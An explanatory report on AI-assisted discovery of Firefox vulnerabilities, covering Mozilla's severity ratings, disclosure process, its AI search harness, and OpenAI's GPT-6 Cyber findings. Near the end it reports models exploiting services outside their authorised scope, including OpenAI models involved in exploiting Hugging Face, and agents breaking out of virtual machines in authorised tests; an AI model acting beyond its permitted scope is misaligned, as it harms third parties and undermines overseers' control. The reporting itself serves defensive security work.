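# The 81 high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities found with GPT-6 Cyber, and Mozilla's fixes

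## How a Firefox vulnerability is reported, rated and fixed

On 5 November 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that its researchers had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox, flaws an attacker could use to do something the browser should prevent. They used GPT-6 Cyber, a restricted model trained, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities within limits researchers set. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, rated all 81 high severity, the second-highest of its four ratings. OpenAI gave Mozilla's engineers evidence, repeatable tests and proposed fixes, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), and Mozilla had already begun to release fixes.

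### Web pages, memory and the sandbox

Attackers target browsers because browsers run code from strangers. A web page can contain programs, fonts, images, video and 3D graphics, and the browser processes all of it on the user's computer as soon as the page opens. An attacker who knows of a mistake in any of the components involved only needs to get someone to open a page that exploits it, through a link, an advertisement or a hacked site the person already trusts.

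Many of these mistakes are memory-safety bugs, errors in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. In a use-after-free, the program frees a piece of memory and later uses it as if it still held the old contents. If an attacker has put other data there in the meantime, the program may act on that data, and in the worst case the attacker can run their own code inside the browser. In an out-of-bounds error, the program reads or writes past the end of the memory it set aside for an item, which can lead to the same result.

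Firefox limits the damage an attack can do by splitting itself into processes, which the operating system keeps apart. Web pages run in content processes that have few rights, and this restricted environment is called the sandbox. A separate parent process has the rights of an ordinary program and can, for example, open the user's files. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives the example of a flaw in the part of Firefox that compiles JavaScript. An attacker who exploits it can run code, but only in a sandboxed process that serves a single site. To reach the rest of the computer, the attacker usually needs at least one more vulnerability, called a sandbox escape, and also has to defeat protections in the operating system, such as the random placement of data in memory. Security researchers call working attack code an exploit, and they call several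 exploits used together a chain.

Mozilla may rate a sandbox escape high even if an attacker cannot use it alone. One flaw that Mozilla (2025) fixed in Firefox 144, and rated high, let "a compromised web process" read and write out of bounds in a more privileged process by using manipulated graphics data. An attacker could use it only after another attack had succeeded, so this flaw alone would not endanger someone who visited a malicious page.

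### Mozilla's four ratings

Engineers use the ratings to decide how urgently to work on a flaw. The definitions and examples below come from Mozilla's *Severity Ratings*.

| Rating | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | An urgent problem that puts Firefox users in ongoing or immediate danger | Flaws that attackers already exploit, in Firefox or another browser; certain flaws that could spread by themselves or are exceptionally easy to exploit |
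| High | An exploitable flaw that could lead to the compromise of many users and requires nothing from them beyond normal browsing | Most memory-safety bugs; sandbox escapes; theft of any file from the computer; disclosure of detailed browsing history |
| Moderate | A flaw that would be high but needs unusual or complex actions from the user, or has limited scope; also one that gives an attacker information or a position to use with other flaws | Detecting which files exist on the computer; traces of private browsing left on a desktop computer's disk |
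| Low | A flaw with clear security implications that attackers typically cannot exploit, or that is very limited or takes too long to exploit | Most ways of making the browser crash or hang; detecting an earlier visit to one particular site |

Mozilla distinguishes critical flaws from high ones by the current risk to users, not by any technical difference. A flaw that a researcher reports privately and no attacker has yet used is therefore normally rated high at most. Some critical flaws lead Mozilla to issue an extra update immediately.

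Mozilla lowers a rating when circumstances severely constrain an attacker. It rates a flaw moderate at most if an attack works only when the user has already opened the browser's developer tools. The same limit applies to a memory error that appears only when the computer runs out of memory, unless someone can show precisely how to trigger it. Some crashes do not count as security bugs, such as one that brings down only a content process and that an attacker cannot exploit.

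Mozilla can rate a vulnerability high even if nobody has a working exploit for it. Its engineers generally do not build exploits to test whether an attacker could use a flaw in practice. They go by the crash symptoms reported by AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs, and assume that an attacker could exploit any such error with enough effort. This keeps them from wrongly dismissing a dangerous flaw and leaves more time to find and fix others. It also means that the high rating covers a very broad range of flaws, from some that may be close to a working attack to others that may never be useful to an attacker.

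Other browser makers define severity levels differently. *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, bases the critical rating on which parts of the system an attacker can reach. The rating covers memory corruption that web content can trigger in the main browser process. It also covers complete chains of flaws that run code outside the sandbox, though the individual flaws in such a chain get lower ratings. A count of "high" flaws in Firefox is therefore not directly comparable with one for Chrome.

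### CVSS scores

Outside Mozilla, the common measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, a scorer answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score. A score of 9.0 or more is "critical".

That label can differ from Mozilla's. CVE-2026-84119 (a CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) is a sandbox escape caused by a use-after-free in the code that handles navigation between pages. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 155 on 1 September 2026. CESNET's *Mozilla opravuje přes 30 zranitelností*, a bulletin from the operator of the Czech academic network, rates it 9.6, or critical. Mozilla (2026) rated it high in its advisory for Firefox 155. The two ratings are compatible because Mozilla defines a sandbox escape as high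 severity unless there is a special danger to users, such as attacks already under way.

CVSS scores also vary with the scorer. AWS's *CVE-2026-84119* (2026), Amazon's entry for the same flaw, has a score of 8.3. Behind the 9.6 and the 8.3 lie the same answers to seven of the eight questions: the attack comes over the network, needs no account, requires some action from the user, has effects beyond the component that contains the flaw, and can do serious harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. The scorers disagree only about whether the attack's complexity is low or high. In the formula, low complexity has a weight of 0.77 and high complexity 0.44, and this weight multiplies the part of the score that measures ease of attack:

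- With low complexity, ease of attack comes to 2.8 and damage to 6.0. Their sum times 1.08, the factor for effects that spread, rounds up to 9.6.
- With high complexity, ease of attack falls to 1.6 while damage stays at 6.0, and the result rounds up to 8.3.

A sandbox escape can reasonably be scored as easy or hard to exploit. It may be easy to trigger once an attacker controls a content process, but gaining that control usually takes another vulnerability, and scorers have to decide for themselves how to count that.

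The ratings differ much more for CVE-2026-84140, a weakness in how Firefox keeps sites apart, which Mozilla fixed in the same release. Mozilla rated it low, but Averlon's *CVE-2026-84140* lists it at 9.8, above the sandbox escape. Sorting the Firefox 155 flaws by the numerical scores would therefore put one of Mozilla's least urgent fixes ahead of one of its most urgent.

The CVSS scores may come from outside Mozilla. In an older Firefox record reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the section containing the CVSS answers. Outside scorers often have little more than a one-line title to go on, because Mozilla keeps the details private for months. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-13024*, which covers a 2025 Firefox flaw, uses Mozilla's severity rating and warns that CVSS scores can differ between vendors. Mozilla's rating is the better guide to how serious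 a Firefox flaw is, because the people who assign it can read the full report.

### From private report to public record

Reports come from Mozilla's own security teams, outside researchers (some of them seeking a cash reward), engineers who find a flaw while doing other work, and crash data. Mozilla's *Security/Firefox/Security Bug Life Cycle* describes what happens to the reports next. Outside researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the software's maker privately and publish details only after a fix. Some set a deadline, often 60 or 90 days, after which they publish even if the flaw hasn't been fixed.

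Each report gets a record in Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker. Most Bugzilla records are public, but Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs* explains that outsiders can learn only a security record's number, not its title, its comments or the names of the people involved. A store of unfixed flaws attracts attackers, and bholley (2016), in *On the Right Fix, and Why the Bugzilla Breach Made Me Proud*, recalled a breach of the tracker the summer before.

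The security team then triages the report, deciding whether it is real and serious and who should deal with it. The team checks that it can reproduce the problem, goes back to the reporter if it can't, assigns a severity rating and gives the right engineers access to the hidden record. Mozilla gives critical and high flaws top priority and assigns each to an engineer. It expects that engineer to comment within three days with a rough estimate of when a fix will be ready. Mozilla aims to fix critical flaws within two weeks and high ones within six, which leaves some time for testing and release before a 60-day deadline. Once engineers understand the cause, they also look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code.

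Engineers have to add a fix to Firefox's public source code (they call this landing it) before any user can receive it, so the fix can reveal the vulnerability while users are still exposed. Outsiders watch these changes for clues, and Mozilla has documented some cases of this with Firefox fixes and suspects others. Developers therefore leave words such as "security" or "overflow" out of the description of a change. If they have to test a fix on Mozilla's publicly visible servers, Mozilla advises them to mix it with unrelated work or present it as something else, such as a speed improvement.

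During 2026 Mozilla became much less confident that disguising a fix would conceal the flaw. Its older rules, preserved in *security-approval.rst* as they stood at Firefox 149, let developers land fixes for lesser flaws and very recent mistakes on their own, but required the security team's approval for most fixes for high-severity flaws. The current *Security Bug Approval Process* requires approval only for fixes to sandbox escapes, flaws that let a content process attack the parent process. Mozilla reasons that AI tools can now work out from most fixes what the flaw was and how to trigger it, so fixing flaws quickly protects users better than concealing them. A shorter approval queue helps narrow the patch gap, the time between a public fix and an updated browser.

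A sandbox escape like CVE-2026-84119 needs approval under either set of rules. The developer has to state how easily someone could work out the flaw from the change, which older versions have it, and how likely the fix is to break something else. The security team can then let the fix in immediately, delay it until shortly before a release, or hold back the accompanying test, which can show exactly how to trigger the flaw. Mozilla used to keep all of these tests out of the public code at first, but now asks for this only when the flaw is unusually hard to work out or trigger. In those cases, the test has to stay out for at least four weeks after the release that contains the fix.

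A fix goes first into Nightly, the test version built from the newest code, then into Beta, and finally into the release that most people use. If waiting would be too dangerous, engineers copy the fix straight into Beta. Testers who did not write the fix check that it works, which matters because Mozilla will soon disclose the flaw publicly.

Severe flaws also need to be fixed in older versions of Firefox. Organisations that do not want new features every few weeks can use an Extended Support Release (ESR), which Mozilla keeps for about a year and changes mainly to fix security flaws. Mozilla automatically considers critical and high-severity flaws for fixing in these releases. Copying a fix into older code can be risky because the fix may depend on changes that the older code never received.

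Three ESR versions were in use in September 2026. The newest, ESR 153, dates from 21 July, according to Mozilla's *Firefox ESR Release Notes* (2026), and its predecessor was ESR 140. The third, ESR 115, is kept for people on Windows 7 to 8.1 and macOS 10.12 to 10.14, according to Mozilla's *Firefox ESR 115.26.0, ESR 128.13, and ESR 140.1.0 released*. Neowin's *Firefox on Windows 7 refuses to die, gets another six months* reported that Mozilla had promised these users security updates only until the end of August 2026, after which it would reconsider. ESR 115 still received fixes in September. The fix for CVE-2026-84119 went into Firefox 155 and ESR 153.2, 140.15 and 115.40. Debian's *CVE-2026-84119* lists it in three versions of Thunderbird too, an email program that shares much of Firefox's code. ESR 115 dates from July 2023, so the flaw had probably been in Firefox for at least three years.

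With the release, Mozilla publishes a security advisory, a list of the vulnerabilities it has fixed. The advisory for Firefox 155 has 29 entries, 13 of them rated high. The entry for CVE-2026-84119 gives a one-line title, the rating and the reporter, Yaqoub Aldurayhim, who also found four other flaws on the list. Mozilla issues the CVE numbers itself. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-84125* (2026), which covers another of Aldurayhim's findings, shows that Mozilla reserved the number and published the entry on the day of the release. A flaw that reached only Nightly or Beta gets no entry, because most users never had it.

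The number of entries in an advisory is a poor measure of the number of flaws. In the Firefox 155 advisory, Mozilla grouped the flaws that its own staff had found into four entries. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla has since begun to give each internally found memory-safety bug its own entry. A later advisory can therefore look far worse than an earlier one even if the code's quality has not changed. The newsletter adds that software makers are not required to assign CVEs to flaws they find themselves.

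The Bugzilla record stays closed after the release to protect people who are slow to update. Mozilla usually opens it after six months and a couple more releases, so the record for CVE-2026-84119 would open in about March 2027.

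## February to September 2026: the first large AI searches of Firefox

Before 2026, open-source maintainers mostly regarded AI-written security reports as a nuisance, because many looked plausible but were wrong. According to Mozilla, it took little effort to ask a chatbot to find a problem in some code, but an engineer then had to spend time working out that no problem existed. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for vulnerability reports in January 2026 because of this burden, according to SC Media.

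Mozilla's engineers had run into the same problem in their own experiments. Over the previous few years, they had used models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for vulnerabilities by reading risky parts of the Firefox code without running it. Some of the results were promising, but too many were false for Mozilla to use the method widely.

### Anthropic's search with Claude Opus 4.6

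The AI company Anthropic turned to Firefox because it needed a harder test for its models. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). The team therefore collected old Firefox vulnerabilities, and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, reproduced a high percentage of them. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, the researchers then asked it to find unknown flaws in the current version of Firefox.

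They started with the JavaScript engine, the part of Firefox that runs the programs in web pages, because they could study it separately from the rest of the browser. After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free. One researcher confirmed the flaw in the latest Firefox on a separate virtual machine, two colleagues also confirmed it, and the team reported it in Bugzilla with a fix proposed by the model. By then the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the engine.

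The researchers could not check findings as fast as the model produced them. A Mozilla researcher contacted them and, after seeing a few more confirmed flaws, encouraged them to send all their findings in bulk, including crashes that might not matter for security. Over about two weeks, the search covered nearly 6,000 C++ files and led to 112 separate reports. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, told Axios that Mozilla had treated the influx rather like a security incident, with several engineering teams checking reports and writing fixes (*Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*).

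Of the 112 reports, 22 described vulnerabilities that received CVE numbers, and Mozilla rated 14 of those high. Anthropic and Mozilla both published these figures, Mozilla in *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*. The other 90 reports described less serious bugs. Mozilla fixed all 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148, released on 24 February. By Anthropic's count, the 14 rated high equalled almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in 2025.

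Mozilla trusted these reports because it could check them quickly. Each came with a minimal test case, a small input that triggers the bug, which an engineer could run to see the failure. The Firefox team also valued the detailed demonstrations and proposed fixes, though Mozilla's engineers wrote their own fixes and added the first ones to Firefox's code within hours.

In March Mozilla's bug bounty began paying outside researchers only for reports with a simple, reproducible test case. The announcement, on Mozilla's security blog *Attack & Defense* (2026), also gave Mozilla's automated tools seven days to find a new flaw before an outsider could claim a reward for it. Duplicate reports had increased, and some researchers had reported flaws just before Mozilla's own tools found them.

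Ben Asher and colleagues at Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6 could exploit the Firefox flaws it had found. They gave the model the vulnerabilities they had reported and asked it to write exploits that could read and write a file on the target computer. They ran the test several hundred times, for about $4,000, and the model succeeded with only two vulnerabilities. Both exploits worked only in a test environment without the sandbox and some other protections, so they would not have compromised an ordinary copy of Firefox. The model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which favoured defenders, but the researchers did not expect that gap to last long.

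### How Mozilla's harness works

After fixing the bugs Anthropic first reported, Mozilla built its own search system using the computers and software it already had for fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or unexpected inputs to make it fail. The system's central part is a harness, software that gives an AI model code, tools and tasks and checks its results. Mozilla started with a small search for sandbox escapes using Opus 4.6, while engineers watched and adjusted the instructions. Once that worked, it ran many searches at once.

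Mozilla chooses which files or functions to search, partly by human judgement and partly from automated signals. Each job runs on its own temporary virtual machine and examines one file. In the basic instruction, Mozilla tells the model that the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. Because the model is told this even when there is no bug, it would produce many false reports if nothing checked its answers.

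The model tests each suspected bug by writing an input that should trigger it and running Firefox with that input. If nothing happens, the model can revise its idea or drop it. Firefox runs in a special build with a tool such as AddressSanitizer, and Mozilla treats a crash in such a build as strong evidence of a memory-safety bug, according to Techzine. This test filters out explanations that sound convincing but are wrong, and GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 did not have it in Mozilla's earlier experiments. A second model then reviews the first model's results to remove more errors before engineers spend time on them.

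To find sandbox escapes, the harness has to simulate an attacker who has already taken over a content process. Mozilla therefore lets the model change Firefox's source code, as long as the changed code runs only inside the sandbox. The model can try to attack the parent process from there. The bug bounty has similar rules for outside researchers.

The jobs save their findings in shared storage, and the system compares them with issues Mozilla already knows about. Separate jobs, fuzzers and outside researchers can all find the same flaw, so removing duplicates saves engineers from investigating it several times. The remaining findings go through the usual process of triage, repair and release.

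People still do much of this work. More than 100 people contributed code, and others ran the system, triaged reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Feedback from the engineers who received the reports also helped improve the search. Other projects may be able to reuse a harness, but Mozilla expects each to need its own system around it, fitted to its code and working methods. Sylvestre Ledru, a director of engineering at Mozilla, said in a talk recorded in Pass the SALT's *Firefox & security LLM* (2026) that models can speed up some security work, but that engineers have to review their output and fit the models carefully into existing practices.

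The system produced results before Mythos Preview arrived. By mid-April, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) reported that Mozilla had found dozens of vulnerabilities beyond those from Anthropic. Mozilla fixed 60 to 70 security bugs a month in February and March, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

### Mythos Preview and the 423 fixes in April

Mozilla designed its system to make switching models easy. When Anthropic gave it early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model restricted to selected partners, Mozilla could use it immediately. The new model was better at finding possible bugs, building test cases and explaining what the bugs could do.

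Firefox 150, released on 21 April, contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found in this first trial, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026). In a longer account on 7 May, Mozilla reported that 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

Mozilla's official advisory, *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150* (2026), has 43 entries rather than one for each of the 271 vulnerabilities. Three of the entries group together 316 bugs that Mozilla found by various methods, which led to questions about how it had counted the 271. The advisory separately credits Anthropic's researchers with three vulnerabilities, one high-severity and two moderate, that they had reported a couple of months earlier.

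Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases. The table below shows its breakdown. For the last three rows, Mozilla gives only a combined total of 111, which it says is split roughly equally.

| How the bugs were found | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
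| Mozilla's harness with other models | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | About 37 |

Mozilla's AI system therefore accounted for about 345 of the 423 fixes, or roughly four in five. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* attributes only 271 to AI, which leaves out the Mythos Preview findings fixed in other releases and all bugs found with other models. Some of the outside reporters may also have used AI.

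Mozilla fixed an average of 21.5 security bugs a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard, which fits the range of 20 to 30 that Mozilla shows. At that rate, it would have fixed 258 in the whole year, fewer than the 271 from Mythos Preview in Firefox 150 alone. April's total was almost 20 times the 2025 average. Without its AI system, Mozilla would have fixed about 78 that month, still more than three times the average. It had also seen a significant rise in outside reports.

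The figures do not show how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview and how much from the harness or the effort Mozilla put into the search. Davi Ottenheimer, president of the security consultancy flyingpenguin, criticised Mozilla for not comparing the model with cheaper ones or with existing tools. Ottenheimer put two cheaper Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, into a custom harness and reported finding eight vulnerabilities in two minutes for 75 cents. Two of the eight matched flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

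This test was too small to show that cheaper models could have done the whole search. But it supports Mozilla's view that much of the improvement came from the harness, and Mozilla had already used Opus 4.6 to find serious flaws. A fair comparison would give several models the same code, harness and budget, then count the flaws that engineers confirmed.

### What fuzzing had missed

Fuzzers try many inputs quickly, but some flaws appear only when several unlikely conditions occur together, and random changes to a web page may never produce that combination. A model that reads the code can work out which conditions the flaw requires and create them deliberately.

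During the Opus 4.6 search, Mozilla noticed that some of the model's less serious findings were failed internal checks of the sort that fuzzers often find, but that it also found types of logic error that fuzzers had not. In May Mozilla made 12 reports from the later searches public, months earlier than it normally would, so that other software makers could judge the results.

One of the 12 described a 15-year-old flaw in how Firefox handles a label on web forms. To trigger it, the model had to combine unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser, including the limit on nested operations and the system that clears unused memory. Another flaw, 20 years old, was in the code for XSLT, a language for converting documents. An operation could move a table of data in memory while another part of the code was still using the old location.

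Some of the flaws needed only simple tests. A very small page with an unusual table could overflow a number in Firefox's layout code, which fuzzers had missed for years. Mozilla also found an error in the compiler for WebAssembly, a format for fast programs on web pages, although its own staff and outside researchers had fuzzed that code extensively. In another case, the model imitated a malicious DNS server (a server that translates website names into network addresses) and made Firefox's parent process read memory it should not have.

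Several of the reports concerned the boundary between the sandbox and the parent process, which is hard to fuzz. Some of these flaws depended on the precise timing of messages between processes. In one, the parent process mistakenly trusted images sent to it as wallpaper, so a compromised content process could make it decode any image. An attacker would still have needed a flaw in an image decoder to escape the sandbox this way. To find this problem, the model had to recognise that the image came from a less trusted part of the browser, which is hard to detect with an automated test.

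These 12 examples show that the model could find subtle flaws in code that people and fuzzers had examined for years. Mozilla chose them to cover different parts of the browser and calls the selection "somewhat arbitrary", so they can't be used to estimate how common such flaws were among the 271.

Some of Firefox's defences held. JavaScript objects can share properties through a common template called a prototype, and researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by getting the parent process to alter its prototypes. Mozilla had then blocked the whole approach by making the prototypes unchangeable by default, instead of fixing each attack separately. The harness's logs recorded many failed attempts by the models to use this approach, which showed Mozilla that its design change had also stopped attacks nobody had reported.

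### Holley's argument that defenders can win

In *The zero-days are numbered*, Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, used the April results to argue that Firefox contains a finite number of vulnerabilities and that defenders can now hope to find them all. Zero-days are vulnerabilities that a software maker does not yet know about.

Holley began by explaining why attackers have had the advantage. A browser contains too much code for its makers to examine all of it thoroughly, while an attacker needs only one way in. Browser makers therefore expected exploits to continue, and tried to make them so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them and even those attackers would use them sparingly. Separate layers of defence raised the cost, but each layer had flaws. Mozilla was also writing more of Firefox in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.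 But it could not stop other work to replace decades of C++ code, and Rust does not prevent every kind of flaw.

Fuzzers covered some parts of Firefox much better than others, leaving gaps that attackers could use. The best human researchers found flaws in the less covered parts by reasoning about the code, but such people are scarce and their work is slow. An attacker could spend months of expert work looking for a single flaw, while Mozilla could not afford to have experts examine every part of the browser that closely.

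Holley judged that Mythos Preview had closed this gap. Mozilla had found no type or complexity of vulnerability that people could find but the model could not. If machines can find everything that experts can, defenders can search the whole browser cheaply, and an attacker gains much less from months of human effort.

Holley concluded that the search could finish and that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." He thought it unlikely that future models would discover kinds of vulnerability that people cannot understand, which would leave plenty for a stronger attacker even after today's flaws were fixed. Every flaw Mozilla had seen from the model was one that an elite human researcher could have found, and developers had designed Firefox in separate parts so that people could reason about whether it worked correctly.

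The argument is persuasive about the cost of searching. When only experts could find a certain kind of flaw, the side that could concentrate its experts on one target had an advantage. Cheap searches reduce that advantage if defenders get good models early and can fix what they find. Mozilla had early access and a large team, but many open-source projects have neither.

The April results give less support to the claim that defenders can find every flaw. The first trial found 271 vulnerabilities, but this doesn't show how many remained. Repeated searches of the same code with different models would provide better evidence if they found fewer and fewer new flaws. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all the hidden bugs, and OpenAI confirmed this when it later found 81 more high-severity flaws.

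Firefox also changes constantly, so having a finite number of flaws in today's version does not help much if developers add new ones as quickly as others find the old ones. Holley warned in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that the complexity of bugs could grow as fast as the ability to find them. Holley proposed keeping critical software understandable to humans. Mozilla also planned to have its harness examine changes as developers added them to Firefox, which would catch some new flaws before they reached users. It expected this to work at least as well as searching file by file.

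### OpenAI's models and the searches from May to September

Mozilla had experimented with OpenAI's GPT-4 on Firefox well before 2026, but it is much less clear when Mozilla began using OpenAI's newer models in its harness. In its May account, Mozilla credited about 37 of April's fixes to models other than Mythos Preview, without naming them. Some or all of these models may have been Anthropic's, since Mozilla had begun with Opus 4.6.

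By then an OpenAI model was a plausible choice for this work. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) reported on 13 May that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos. GPT-5.5 was generally available, so defenders could use a model of that strength without Anthropic's permission. Attackers could too, although OpenAI could restrict what it allowed users to do.

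The earliest clear statement that someone had found Firefox flaws with a newer OpenAI model came on 22 June, when OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced an expansion of the company's programme to help organisations find and fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 and Codex Security, its code-scanning tool, had helped "defenders" find and confirm vulnerabilities in Firefox and other widely used software. It did not identify these defenders or say how many vulnerabilities they found in Firefox. The defenders could have been Mozilla's engineers, outside researchers or OpenAI's partners, so the statement does not establish that Mozilla was using GPT-5.5.

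OpenAI also wrote that it had used its models to find and fix "critical vulnerabilities in major browsers". It did not name the browsers in that sentence, and it may not have meant "critical" in the sense of Mozilla's rating.

Mozilla kept using AI to search for vulnerabilities through the summer. In July, members of the Firefox security team presented this work at a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where they met researchers and other browser makers. Braun and Kerschbaumer, reporting on July to September, wrote that Mozilla was still using "frontier LLMs", the most advanced language models, to find and fix security bugs. They did not name the models or say how many bugs the models had found, so there is no figure for those months to compare with April's 423.

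They did report that many recent releases had contained more security fixes. Arghire (2026) reported in *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities* that Chrome and Firefox updates near the end of September together fixed over 100 vulnerabilities. Some could have let attackers run code or escape the sandbox. That month Mozilla began releasing new versions of Firefox more often to get fixes to users sooner.

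## November 2026: what OpenAI found in Firefox with GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber by giving GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model it introduced in September 2026, further training in security research. At first, only selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's most restricted access programme for security teams, could use it. They could run it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or connect their own software to it. OpenAI plans to extend access to all Daybreak Red customers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributed the cautious release to concern that the model could make cyberattacks far more powerful if the wrong people used it.

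### Access and refusals

Ordinary OpenAI models refuse many requests from security researchers because the same requests could come from criminals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company relaxes these restrictions for people it approves. Members of Daybreak Blue get general-purpose models without the filters that normally block security requests, though the models themselves still refuse some tasks. Members of Daybreak Red also get models that OpenAI trained for security work and trained to refuse less.

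OpenAI's security models refuse far fewer requests than its general-purpose models. In August OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Cyber, the predecessor of GPT-6 Cyber, completed 95.0% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model OpenAI had built it from, completed 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI later built a test called RemoteExploitBench from flaws in three widely used server programs. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused every one, InternetUA reported. Because of these refusals, a security model can score far above a general-purpose one without being much more skilled.

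OpenAI checks the identity of applicants, monitors what they do and requires them to confirm legally that their work is authorised. Since September it has also required individual members to log in with a physical security key. When it launched GPT-6 Cyber, it added safeguards meant to detect misuse and tightened its rules against work that could disrupt industrial equipment or endanger lives, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026).

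### The "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to judge whether a model has dangerous abilities. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that the rating means Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them across several well-protected systems, without a person directing each step. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Cyber only "High" in August. OpenAI responded to Astra's rating with stricter isolation, encryption of the stored model and closer monitoring.

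OpenAI uses the word "critical" to rate a model's abilities, while Mozilla uses it for flaws that put Firefox users in immediate danger. Mozilla rated none of the 81 flaws critical.

### Test scores

OpenAI's main published measure of GPT-6 Cyber's skill is ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI agent in a controlled environment can turn a known vulnerability into an exploit that runs the attacker's code. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, the previous security model. Astra therefore already had most of the improvement, and further security training added about six percentage points.

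ExploitGym starts from a known flaw, so it does not measure how well a model finds new ones in a browser. It is more relevant to judging how dangerous a known flaw is. In a test closer to real searching, OpenAI had the models attack web applications without seeing their source code. GPT-6 Cyber succeeded in 40.3% of cases and Astra in 32%, according to InternetUA. Firefox's source code is public, however, so a model searching it for flaws can read the code.

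OpenAI ran these tests itself, but the security company Irregular tested Astra separately. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a set of challenges called FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. To solve some of them, a model has to discover a new vulnerability. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol performed as follows:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
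|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Success roughly doubled on medium and hard challenges, and rose more than fourfold on easy ones. These results are for Astra, but they are good evidence that OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber on a much stronger model than the one it used a few months earlier.

### Keeping to authorised targets

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber not to exploit services outside the scope it has permission to attack. In tests without the safety instructions OpenAI gives the model in normal use, it stayed within scope in 99.93% of cases, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The failure rate fell from about one case in 18 to about one in 1,400. With the safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within scope in every case.

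This matters for browser work because an agent looking for ways to escape a sandbox, which is a restricted environment, usually runs in one itself. OpenAI models have already gone too far. Some were involved in exploiting Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, though OpenAI said in August that GPT-5.6 Cyber was not among them. OpenAI has also used GPT-6 Cyber with other models in authorised attacks on its own systems, where the agents combined several vulnerabilities to break out of small virtual machines, according to InternetUA.

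The improvement is large, but large searches involve enough work that even rare failures can add up. At a failure rate of 0.07%, 10,000 similar cases would produce about seven violations. The perfect score with safety instructions is more reassuring, though the test could have missed very rare failures.

### The 81 new flaws and the 30 known ones

OpenAI's researchers sent Mozilla the 81 new vulnerabilities with evidence, repeatable tests and suggested fixes. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Cyber had shown 30 known issues to be more serious than people had thought.

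Bot Mutiny points out that all the figures in the announcement come from OpenAI. The count of 81 is more trustworthy than a score on one of OpenAI's own tests, because Mozilla rated the flaws' severity and had to accept them as real before fixing them. Mozilla also credited OpenAI in its advisory for Firefox 159, according to a Crypto Briefing report that Bot Mutiny cites.

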